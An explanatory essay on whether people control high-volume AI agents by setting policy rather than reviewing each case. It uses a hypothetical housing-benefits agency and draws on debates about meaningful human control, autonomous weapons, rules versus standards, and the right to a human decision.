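# Directing High-Volume AI Operations: Setting Policy versus Deciding Individual Cases

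## What it means to direct AI agents by policy instead of case by case

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as approving a claim or running a command, without a person performing each step. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes such systems as pursuing complex goals "with only limited human oversight". An organisation can run so many agents that its staff could never read every decision. People then direct the work mostly in advance, by writing the rules, setting the goals and choosing which cases should go to a person. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether this amounts to human control.

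### A benefits agency with 5,000 claims an hour

A hypothetical agency uses AI agents to decide claims for housing support. The agents check each application against payroll, bank and tenancy records, then pay the claim, refuse it or ask the claimant for more evidence. They decide 5,000 claims for each hour of reviewer time the agency has. A reviewer who spends one minute on each claim gets through 60 in that hour, or 1.2% of the total. The agency's coverage, the share of decisions that a person reviews, is therefore 1.2%, and the other 98.8% of claimants get an answer that no official has looked at.

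A reviewer who opens the bank statements and phones the landlord may need ten minutes for a rent claim instead of one. At that rate, the reviewer can check only six claims an hour, or 0.12% of the total. To check all 5,000, the reviewer would have to spend just 0.72 seconds on each. The agency could hire more people, but even at one minute a claim it would need about 84 reviewers for every one it has now, which would eliminate most of the savings that led it to use agents.

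Real agencies face milder versions of the same pressure. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts had made human checks on AI unworkable, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). In contrast, Department of Veterans Affairs officials have promised to keep humans processing claims, according to *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026), though one member of Congress relayed employees' complaints that the claims technology produces incorrect information.

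Volumes may also grow because claimants use AI. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI tools increasing the number or complexity of requests to government. Some German social courts attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. These attributions may be wrong, and only some of the surges the paper charts begin around the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but easier applications would reduce the agency's coverage further.

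### Setting policy and deciding cases

Policy-level direction means that people set rules, objectives and thresholds in advance and the agents decide the cases, whereas under decision-level direction a person decides or approves each case or action. The housing agency has four tools for directing its agents by policy.

A rule decides a whole class of claims before any of them arrives. The agency might rule that a household earning more than $2,000 a month does not qualify, or that an agent may ask a bank for three months of statements but not a year's worth.

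Objectives, such as "decide within five working days" and "keep wrong refusals as low as possible", give the agents a goal but leave the answer open. These two conflict whenever a document is missing, so someone at the agency has to decide which comes first.

An exception threshold is a value, such as an amount, a risk score or a confidence level, beyond which a case goes to a person. For example, the agency could send a caseworker every claim in which the agents want to recover more than $1,000 from the claimant. Staff time limits the choice of threshold. If it catches 5% of claims, a reviewer who can read 60 an hour will receive 250. A threshold can also miss a claim that is unusual in a way nobody thought to measure. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same point about emergency shut-offs, which work only if people can specify the triggering events beforehand.

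Reviewing aggregate results means looking at totals and patterns, which can expose harm that no single file would show. Every Monday, for example, the agency's managers might compare refusal rates by region, age and type of work, and find that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical research leader whose email agent declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision, a result she would never have chosen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting individual cases from reviewing aggregate results in a hospital, where a radiologist overrides a wrong reading while a safety officer studies the pattern of errors across patients.

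Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda" that sets out the purposes of the work, the limits on what an agent may do, the values that should guide it in cases the rules don't cover, and the conditions for handing a case back to a person. The person then inspects what the agents did and revises the agenda. This revision is essential. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a choice nobody can revisit while the system runs is part of its design and does not count as continuing human involvement.

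A policy directs agents only to the extent that it decides cases in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. One group of 35 first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and on average they still had to decide 10.9 of the 18 actions case by case. A private user could tolerate this, but at the housing agency the same proportion would return about 3,000 claims an hour to a reviewer with time for 60.

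### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and regulators usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, acts and takes in the result. A person in the loop approves each decision, like a caseworker at the agency who signs every refusal. A person on the loop watches the system and intervenes when something looks wrong, like a supervisor who watches the queue with a pause button. A person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews the totals, like the director who sets the income limit and reads the Monday figures.

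*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes how each position usually fails. People in the loop start to rubber-stamp decisions as volume rises, people on the loop lose vigilance, and people over the loop find out late about harm to individuals.

Baum and Laux offer a sharper test, based on cause and effect. An approver is a gate, because no decision comes out without the approver's contribution. A supervisor is a switch, because decisions come out anyway and the supervisor can stop or change them. Suppose the agency holds its refusals overnight. The official is a switch if the letters go out at eight in the morning unless she stops them, and a gate if they cannot go out without her signature. How carefully she reviews them does not affect which she is. Someone who only sets rules in advance is neither a gate nor a switch for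 the claim at hand, because she shapes the conditions for future decisions and cannot change this one. Baum and Laux class this as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, while other writers call it being over the loop.

These labels apply to kinds of decisions rather than to jobs, so one person can hold several positions at once. The agency's director may be over the loop for ordinary claims and in the loop for the few above the threshold.

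The metaphor can also make an operation look better than it is. In a robot's control system, information about what the machine did returns to the operator automatically. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that decision systems lack this feedback. If the agency refuses a claim and the family loses its flat, the agency won't know unless someone checks, so the Monday review is only as good as the information the agency has chosen to collect.

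### Meaningful human control

None of these positions guarantees control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a person whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on. That person is in the loop but controls very little.

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must control a system in a way that keeps them responsible for what it does. It came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 argued that humans, not computers, should keep control of decisions about lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the idea into two necessary conditions, which they meant to apply beyond the military.

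Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the agency exists to help people who cannot afford their rent, its agents should treat a claimant whose wages have stopped differently from one whose wages have doubled. The test is how the system would behave if the reasons or the facts were different, so good results alone are not sufficient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies, but did so by relying on the snow in the background.

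Tracing is the condition that an outcome can be traced to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Nobody meets this condition if the agency's engineers know how the agents misread bank records but think wrong refusals are the director's responsibility, while the director accepts that responsibility but overestimates the agents.

An operation can be under control in this sense without being good. An agency that wanted to refuse as many claims as it could, and whose agents did so, might satisfy both conditions. The definition of tracking also leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for those of designers, legislators and policy-makers as well as those of the person operating the system, and much of the argument about policy-level direction concerns whose reasons the system should track.

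### Three positions and the questions that divide them

Some think policy is enough, because people who set sound rules, objectives and thresholds, and keep them under review, control the operation even when nobody looks at individual cases. Others think a person must judge each case, either to keep control or to properly respect the people affected. A third group wants agents to decide routine cases under a policy and people to decide cases where the stakes are high, the harm is hard to undo or the policy fits badly.

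The first two positions both appeared early in the debate on weapons. Roorda argued that commanders keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy a weapon, while Asaro and O'Connell insisted that an operator decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compared these views and agreed with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but not that existing procedures were good enough to secure it.

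The usual advice for AI agents is now to set policy for some decisions and have people make others case by case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at points chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals as agents prove reliable. Programmers already work this way. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of the loops people write for coding agents and finds human approval in 36% of them, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that touch a live system. Baum and colleagues argue strongly for directing agents in advance, but as a complement to intervening in particular cases. They concede that written agendas and inspection schedules can decay into "oversight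 theatre".

Much depends on whether people can review well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve, and argue that long use of automation erodes the skills needed for reviewing. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action still let through about 40% of those that went beyond the assigned task, while people who had set rules let through about 60%. Yan tested private users in a single short session, not trained officials, and changed several features of the design at once, so the gap between the groups does not show that policies weaken review in general. Still, poor reviewing weakens the argument for having a human decide every case, as well as the argument for a divided system, which relies on the same reviewers for its hardest cases.

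A separate dispute is whether a policy settles the cases it covers. The agency's income limit seems clear until the agents find three months of transfers in a claimant's bank account that were loans from her sister for rent. Baum and colleagues hold that a further fact can always overturn considerations of this kind, and that a longer rule would not have prevented it. A threshold may pick out such claims if they are rare, but if they are common, the agents are settling questions that no human has considered.

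Deciding cases also teaches people about a policy's effects and gaps. A caseworker who handles claims all day, for example, soon learns that the form confuses anyone paid in cash. When agents decide the cases, the organization may gradually lose this knowledge. The director will still see that refusals have risen, but she may have no staff left who can explain the increase.

Fast correction matters more as volume grows. If a faulty rule leads to the wrong answer on 2% of claims, the agency makes 100 wrong decisions for each hour of reviewer time. The errors continue through the revision lag, the time between a policy starting to go wrong and a corrected one taking effect. But a corrected rule can reach every agent at once, whereas a few hundred caseworkers would have to learn it.

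Finally, someone has to answer for the errors a policy is expected to produce. A director who approves a policy with a 1% error rate knows that about 50 of every 5,000 claimants will get the wrong decision, but not which ones. Baum and colleagues argue that she owes those claimants an account even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. Darapaneni and colleagues add that the organisation that deployed the agents remains accountable even when a reviewer has given approval. Neither argument shows that explaining the policy is enough for a wrongly refused claimant, and defenders of a human decision think the claimant is owed more.

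## The case that setting policy is enough

Defenders of policy-level direction hold that people can control a decision long before it is made. Lawyers and philosophers first developed this argument about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, find and attack targets without further human input. Similarly, the housing agency's agents can refuse a claim at night, when the people who wrote their rules aren't working.

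### Planning an attack and launching it

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argued that the law of armed conflict does not require an autonomous weapon to tell a soldier from a civilian, which critics often say a machine cannot do. The law governs the effects of an attack, so a commander may use a crude weapon wherever its crudeness does no harm. A weapon that recognises only large armoured vehicles might be acceptable for an hour in an empty desert but not in a town.

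NATO's procedure has six phases. Staff work out what the commander wants to achieve, select and check targets, compare weapons, assign them, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the results, applying legal limits throughout. The process leads up to what Roorda calls the central decision, the last point at which a human can influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, that point is pulling the trigger. For a cruise missile that its crew can reprogramme in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a platform that hunts for enemy tanks, it comes at launch, before the platform has found any. Whoever makes this decision has to consider how the weapon will probably behave, how good the intelligence is and how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect. If they have doubts, they can shrink the area, shorten the mission, choose more distinctive targets or call it off.

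On this view, people who think humans have left the loop are looking at only a small part of it. Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, similarly criticised discussions of human control for focusing on the operator and the weapon at the moment of use. The word "loop" is used loosely, though. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, treats it as a general term for a decision-making process, and cites a congressman who wants "a very strong human" in it. International texts also allow for control from a distance. A US political declaration quoted by Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, calls for senior officials to oversee military AI "effectively and appropriately", which need not mean approving each attack.

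In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, O'Connell considers the same gap between launch and impact but reaches the opposite conclusion. She argues that a human must make the decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". She sees no meaningful human involvement when a computer kills because engineers programmed it to do so months or years earlier. Her rule might even require countries to refit their intercontinental missiles, which a person launches but nobody can recall. She would allow more automation in defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, so for her, how close to impact the decision must be depends partly on the weapon's purpose.

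The philosopher Peter Asaro worries more about missing judgement than about delay. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) calls for an informed and considered human decision in "each and every use of force". Asaro points out that the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, require interpretation. To decide whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, a soldier has to interpret the civilian's intentions and the likely effects of their actions, and Asaro doubts that anyone can write instructions that do this in advance. In his view, a commander can pass the duty to a subordinate, who is a responsible person, but not to a machine. He adds that similar arguments might apply to eviction or the denial of healthcare, which would cover the housing agency's decisions.

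Asaro accepts that someone who has to approve a stream of targets without time or information "may be no better than an automaton", and a reviewer with 0.72 seconds for each housing claim would be in that position. His standard therefore rules out the agency's operation at its present volume, even if a person approves every claim. Roorda has the stronger argument about time. A delay between a person's decision and the action matters mainly because the facts may change or the planners may have misjudged them, and a rule written carefully last year can be safer than an approval rushed through a second before the action.

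Roorda's account is weaker on unforeseen targets. Under the NATO doctrine he describes, staff who find such a target must gather more information and get approval before attacking it, a step that the tank-hunting platform skips. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for a campaign group that Asaro co-founded, call control at the planning stage "overly permissive", especially where civilians are present. They also reject a uniform protocol for every weapon and use as "overly restrictive". Every housing claim resembles an unforeseen target because it arrives after the agency has written its rules. But the agency can reopen a refusal, so the refusal may not become irreversible until weeks later, when the family loses its flat.

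### From free will to tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted an account of control that did not require the controller to be nearby, and they found one in the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, as long as they have the right kind of control over those actions. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called this kind of control "guidance control" and set two conditions for it.

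The first requirement is that the process leading to an action must respond to reasons in a wide enough range of situations. A woman with agoraphobia may see someone in danger outside and know that she ought to help, but her fear keeps her indoors however strong the reason. The second requirement is that the agent must accept the process as her own and expect others to hold her accountable for the results. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome.

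Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this process beyond the individual mind. In their account, when a commander acts through a weapon, the process by which she decides and acts includes the weapon, its software and the people around it. Fischer and Ravizza's first condition becomes the tracking condition, and their second becomes the tracing condition.

To make tracking more exact, they borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. According to Nozick, a person knows a proposition P only if:

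1. P is true.
2. She believes P.
3. If P were false, she would not believe it.
4. If P were true, she would believe it.

The last two are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen in situations other than the actual one. Suppose a viewer leaves a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC fills the gap with last year's final, which Federer also won. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match in the recording, switches off and concludes that he is the champion. Play resumes and Federer does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have believed it even if he had lost, so she fails the third condition.

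Tracking applies a version of this test twice, once to the facts and once to people's moral reasons. A weapon that tracks the facts would register children near a target if and only if they were there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a threshold for how reliable tracking must be, and that the threshold will vary with the purpose.

A system can be under human control while ignoring its operator, because the reasons it must track need not be the operator's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow a public authority's traffic rules and need not adopt its driver's eccentric interpretation of them. This part of the theory is the most useful to defenders of policy, because it means the housing agency's agents could be under human control by tracking the reasons of the legislators who set the income limit, even if no caseworker sees the claim.

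The theory allows for this kind of control but does not guarantee it. Someone still has to decide whose reasons are relevant, which is a moral and political choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also doubt that commanders will understand their weapons just because the law requires it. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether her staff could switch the weapon off in time. The agency's director faces a similar but less severe problem.

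### Policies as distant reasons

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders the reasons that a system might track by how close they are to its behaviour. Philosophers of action had already noticed that intentions lie at different distances from what people do. A driver turns the wheel because she intends to leave the motorway, and she leaves the motorway because she plans to go home. Joseph Raz added rules and norms, which shape plans much as plans shape movements. The paper puts all of these on a "proximity scale". Proximal reasons are simple and close to the behaviour, while distal ones are more complex and usually work through the reasons nearer to it. Only relative distance matters, so a steering command from Earth is still the most proximal reason for a Mars rover's turn, even if the rover responds 14 minutes later.

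At the housing agency, a caseworker's intention to refuse a particular claim would be a proximal reason. The income limit is more distal, and the legislature's aim of keeping people in their homes is more distal still. Setting policy instead of deciding individual cases removes the caseworker's intention but leaves the other two reasons.

Leaving individual decisions to an automated system can increase human control, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio show with a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to the driver's immediate ("proximal") reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked. It did not respond to his more general intention to arrive safely, because it missed both the lorry and the fact that he was not going to intervene. Better automation would have tracked his reasons more closely. Like the brake pedal,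 a caseworker's signature on every refusal could make the system respond to the caseworker without making it respond to the law's purpose.

Reasons close to a decision can conflict with more distant ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple procedure in which a system follows the closest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a tired driver wants to drive past an accident, but his car follows the legal duty to rescue. It takes over the controls, pulls in and tells him to go and help. Under the same procedure, the agency's policy would override a caseworker who wanted to refuse a claim without reading it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on this order, and a designer could give more weight to the people closest to the decision.

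### Would the agency's decisions change?

Suppose the agency refuses a household that earns $2,100 a month because the income limit is $2,000. If the household earned $1,900 instead, the agents should pay. If the policy-makers' reasons were different and the legislature wanted to help everyone earning up to $2,300, the agents should pay the original claim. If the only difference were the household's bank, the decision should stay the same.

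The agency can run these tests on copies of thousands of old claims, changing one detail at a time. It could hardly do this with caseworkers, who would get tired and start to recognise the files. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, and an operation run by agents may be easier to check for this than one run by people. However, the tests cover only the changes that somebody thinks to make.

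The case is harder when the legislators change their minds and nobody changes the rule. The agents will keep refusing households above $2,000, so taken alone they no longer track the legislators' reasons. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count people and institutions as part of the system, so the agency as a whole could still pass the test if its staff reliably notice the change and rewrite the rule. On this account, policy-level control depends as much on maintaining the policy as on the original policy. The test is also hard to apply where the reasons do not determine what should happen to a claim.

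Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that some ideas of control are too weak. They criticise a model of driving by the psychologist John Michon, which separates strategic planning, such as choosing a destination, from manoeuvring and from operating the pedals. If a machine need only respond to one of these levels, a person counts as in control when it merely follows her general plan. She may be holding "very loose reins", because the plan takes effect through processes she does not understand. A housing director who tells her agents to reduce fraud, and then checks only that they are recovering more money, would be in control in this weak sense, even though her agents might be getting that result by pursuing everyone with irregular wages.

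A defender of policy can accept the warning and reply that it applies to vague policies. Tracking requires the agents' decisions to respond not only to a general plan but also to the director's other reasons, including her wish not to harm honest claimants. She can control the agents more closely by defining income, limiting what they may infer from a bank statement and testing how they respond to altered claims. This is a good reply as long as she can roughly predict how the agents will behave. Roorda noticed the paradox that a commander may want to restrict a weapon more the more sophisticated it is, because she is less sure what it will do. A cautious director might likewise let very capable agents decide only certain kinds of claim.

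### Why rules pay at high volume

Lawyers have a separate argument for deciding things in advance. They distinguish rules, such as "households earning more than $2,000 a month do not qualify", from standards, such as "households that cannot reasonably afford their rent qualify". Someone has to work out what a standard means in each case. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply, so a rule becomes more attractive as the number of cases grows.

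Let *C_R* and *C_S* be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, *a_R* and *a_S* the costs of applying each to one case, and *n* the number of cases. The rule is cheaper overall when

*C_R* + *n a_R* < *C_S* + *n a_S*

or, if the rule is cheaper to apply, when

*n* > (*C_R* − *C_S*) / (*a_S* − *a_R*).

Suppose a detailed rule would cost the agency $200,000 to write and a standard would cost $20,000, and that deciding a claim costs $1 under the rule and $10 under the standard. The rule pays for itself after 20,000 claims, which the agents decide in four hours of reviewer time.

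Mistakes can reverse this result. Rules sometimes apply to people they shouldn't or leave out people they should cover. If the rule gets one more claim in 100 wrong than the standard would, and each mistake costs $500, the rule's cost rises by $5 per claim and the break-even point rises to 45,000. With two extra mistakes in 100, the rule costs more than the standard on every claim, so higher volume increases the loss.

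AI agents also change the calculation by making standards cheap to apply. If an agent could apply the standard for ten cents more per claim than the rule, the agency would need 1.8 million claims to recover the cost of writing the rule, even without any extra mistakes. That weakens the case for precise rules but not necessarily for policy, because a standard that people give to agents in advance is also a policy.

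Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act on a rule if they can easily find out what it requires. A claimant who can look up the income limit knows whether to apply, and whether taking an extra shift would make her ineligible. She can also see whether the agency has treated her like her neighbour, and whom to vote out if she thinks the limit is too low. She couldn't do this if the decision depended on a caseworker's unwritten habits. These benefits of consistency, publicity and democratic authorship depend on the agents applying the published rule. If they read "income" differently from one claim to the next, or if a manager sets a threshold that no legislator has seen, much of the advantage disappears.

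Jerry Mashaw made a fuller defence of administration by policy in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of disability claims in the US Social Security system. He compared three ideas of what makes such decisions acceptable: professionals treat each claimant as a client, hearings resemble a trial, or officials carry out the legislature's policy accurately and at reasonable cost. He called the third bureaucratic rationality. Mashaw argued that it could be just in its own right, and that managers could do more for claimants as a group by giving clear instructions and checking samples of decisions than courts could by reviewing individual cases. But people still read each file in the system he described, so his argument supports managing decisions by policy more directly than it supports leaving people out of them.

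### Turning standards into instructions

Kaplow separated how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A legislature can write a very detailed rule in advance if it is willing to do the work, so the common complaint that rules are too simple for the variety of real cases does not apply to every rule. Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that machines will make such detail practical. Lawmakers would set a complex goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, covering every possible scenario. These would combine the certainty of a rule with the close fit of a standard. A housing claimant, for example, might learn that she qualifies for $640 a month until her new job starts in May.

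This would save the housing agency much of the work of writing detailed rules, but it would also weaken the legislators' control again. The legislators would have voted for the goal, but nobody would have read most of the commands, and a claimant who knew her own directive could not easily tell whether it was consistent with her neighbour's. To show that the catalogue still matched the legislators' reasons, the agency would have to test it the same way it tests its agents.

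Greater computing power might also favour standards. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that better legal search and prediction make standards less uncertain, which reduces their main disadvantage compared with fixed rules. Lawmakers could then rely more on law that courts and officials develop as they apply it to new situations. For the agency, that would mean writing a broader policy and gradually filling it in through decisions on unfamiliar claims, which someone would have to make.

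## The case for and against a right to a human decision

The housing agency's director might control her agents very well through policy, and a claimant who was refused might still be dissatisfied. The claimant wants a person to look at her case, whether or not the operation as a whole responds to the legislature's reasons. If the claimant has a right to have a person look at her case, good policy cannot substitute for it.

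The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) retells this as perhaps the most powerful story in favour of the right, but argues against the right.

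Huq takes the right to a human decision to mean that a person judges the case after the system has classified the claimant. A right to some human involvement would change nothing, because people choose the goals and training data of every system. European data protection law contains a version of the right as Huq defines it. He finds that none of the usual arguments justifies a general right of this kind, and proposes an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He was writing about tools that make predictions from past data, before agents could read a claimant's letter and answer it.

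### Protection against error

An official who makes more mistakes than a machine can still be useful, because the official can ask a claimant for facts about her case that she knows and no record contains. Taylor presumably had the information needed to correct her case.

Huq replies that adding a person to a good system often makes it worse. When probation officers overrode the scores of risk-assessment tools, their predictions became less accurate. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew, and almost doubled in some places. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look found far fewer.

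The studies of probation officers concern predictions, about which the official may know little that the tool does not. But Taylor's problem was a false match, which an official can check. Huq accepts that differences between judges are not errors in themselves, which also weakens the sentencing example.

Whether review reduces errors depends heavily on which cases reach the reviewer. Let *p* be the share of reviewed refusals that are wrong, *c* the catch rate (the share of those wrong refusals that the reviewer stops) and *r* the share of correct refusals that the reviewer reverses by mistake. Review removes more errors than it adds when

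*p c* > (1 − *p*) *r*

or, rearranged, when

*p* > *r* / (*c* + *r*).

Suppose a reviewer at the housing agency catches 80% of wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses 5% of correct ones. The break-even point, where she corrects as many errors as she creates, is then reached when 5.9% of the refusals she reviews are wrong. If she reviews 1,000 refusals of which 50 are wrong, she corrects 40 errors and creates about 48. If she instead reviews only the 100 claimants who ask, 30 of whom were wrongly refused, she corrects 24 errors and creates three or four. The agency might also decide that turning away an eligible family is twice as bad as paying an ineligible one, which would lower the break-even point to about 3% and justify reviewing all 1,000.

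Huq doubts that appeals sort people this well. Alongside the Catherine Taylors there will be "Elizabeth Taylors", who appeal without a good claim, and a reviewer cannot easily tell the two groups apart. Wealth, education and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Even in the favourable example above, 20 wrongly refused claimants never appeal. Huq would rather spend the money on testing and repairing the system, which helps everyone, and he worries that correcting cases one by one delays the repair.

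He therefore writes that the question about Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made an error in her case. That conclusion is hard to accept. Huq is right that no system can guarantee every claimant a correct answer, but once an agency learns that it has refused an eligible family, a low overall error rate does not justify leaving the refusal in place. An audit might show that the background checks are unreliable, but Taylor would still have no housing assistance until someone reopened her file. Individual reviews can also help auditors find faults, as Huq acknowledges.

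### Dignity and being heard

People may want to explain themselves even when doing so will not change the result. Jerry Mashaw, who defended bureaucratic rationality in disability claims, also wrote that losing the chance to justify our actions denies our self-worth. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that fair procedure shows respect by treating people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. If so, an agency wrongs a claimant when it rejects her claim without listening to her, even if the rejection is correct.

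Huq answers that a human may show her less respect than a machine would. At a busy benefits office, she might have to describe her debts to a powerful stranger who judges her in a few minutes and may dislike her. She might prefer to tell a machine. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human is partly a habit, which our children may not share.

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese endorses this reply and expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions, at least where machines do better. He points out that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with an automated tool, and that customers who need it are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. But eBay customers can shop elsewhere, and Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that people dealing with a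 public agency have no such alternative.

The miserable benefits office is a good answer to the view that any human will do, but not to a claimant who wants a proper hearing from an official with time to listen. Some writers go further and argue that a state has a moral claim to its citizens' allegiance only if they can take part in decisions about themselves. Huq does not find this view compelling, but he admits that he may not have a complete response to it. Evidence about accuracy is unlikely to settle that disagreement.

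### Equity, mercy and rules that misfire

The classic argument for departing from a rule is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle observed that laws have to be general, so some cases will not fit them even if the legislator did nothing wrong. Equity means correcting the law in those cases by deciding as the legislator would have if he had been there. Aristotle compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

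The housing claimant whose sister lent her the rent would benefit from a ruler like that. If the agents count every transfer into her account as income, she is over the limit, but the legislators are unlikely to have wanted a loan counted as wages.

But Aristotle also recommended in the *Rhetoric* that well-drafted laws settle as much as possible and leave as little as possible to judges, because legislators can deliberate for a long time, while judges decide quickly and friendship or hatred may sway them. His argument supports giving someone the power to correct a rule when it gives a bad result, which is much less than requiring a human decision on every claim.

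Huq argues that a legislature that chooses a fixed rule has already decided that other facts do not matter. This is plausible for facts the legislators considered and left out, but Aristotle was concerned with facts that never occurred to them. Huq's better reply is that an agency that discovers a missing fact should build it into the system for everyone. After one claimant has explained about her sister, the agents can ask all claimants about loans, but someone still has to listen to that first claimant.

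Mercy is a weaker basis for a right than equity, which gives a claimant what the law was meant to give her. Mercy spares someone a result that the law intends, as when an official writes off a dying man's debt. As Huq points out, nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it cannot entitle anyone to a human decision. A claimant might still reasonably want a way to ask for mercy, but for that she needs only access to an official with the power to grant it.

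People also object to being judged as members of a group. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. The owner's belief fails the same test as the Wimbledon viewer's belief about Federer.

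Refusing a claimant because most people with similar bank transfers hide income is like the owner's inference, while refusing her because of her own payslip is like the friend's observation. Huq thinks this difference matters for blame and deterrence but not for predictions, and adds that machines can examine individual evidence too. The second point matters more at the housing agency, where the agents already read each claimant's records. The agency can largely meet the objection by forbidding the agents to refuse anyone solely because of how similar people behave.

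In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi argue that people and machines make decisions in different ways. For that reason, they criticise the common argument that automation would be an improvement because human decision-makers are biased and make mistakes. Judging people involves emotional, moral and personal considerations, and automation shifts attention towards whatever an organisation can quantify. An algorithm may therefore do very well, but on a narrower question than the one an official used to answer.

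This is a difficulty for Huq's proposal, because an agency can calibrate its agents only against something it can measure. It can count how many refused families were eligible, but it will struggle to measure whether the agents made reasonable allowances for a widow who missed a deadline after a funeral. Officials may not make reasonable allowances either. Huq warns that giving them more room for empathy also gives them more room for prejudice, which is harder to correct in hundreds of officials than in one system. He and Coglianese both make an exception for fundamental value choices, where machines may not do as well as people, and Coglianese makes another for one-off circumstances. Their position therefore allows an unusual claim to be sent to a person, provided that a person or system recognises it as unusual.

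### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

Officials who refuse a claim usually have to say why, and AI can now write the explanation. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) argues that in most cases the reasons should come from a person who has considered what the claimant said. He discusses a plan in Nevada to have a Google-hosted AI system draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise every draft, but Pasquale fears that referees will approve plausible drafts to raise their measured productivity. Claimants might then find these rulings hard to overturn, because courts tend to defer to a referee's findings of fact.

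Pasquale argues partly from what he thinks AI lacks. He describes generative AI as "merely a next-token predictor", without the experience that helps a judge understand what a refusal will do to someone. This will not persuade people who expect AI to weigh evidence as well as a referee does. The argument about responsibility is stronger because it would hold even if the AI reasoned perfectly. A referee who signs a ruling holds a public office and can be made to defend it, so the claimant has someone to argue with. Pasquale wants such a person for each case, whereas tracing requires one only for the operation as a whole.

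Huq points out that governments often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that automated decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they designed the system. Because those reasons are fixed in code, officials may find it harder to change them afterwards to suit the result.

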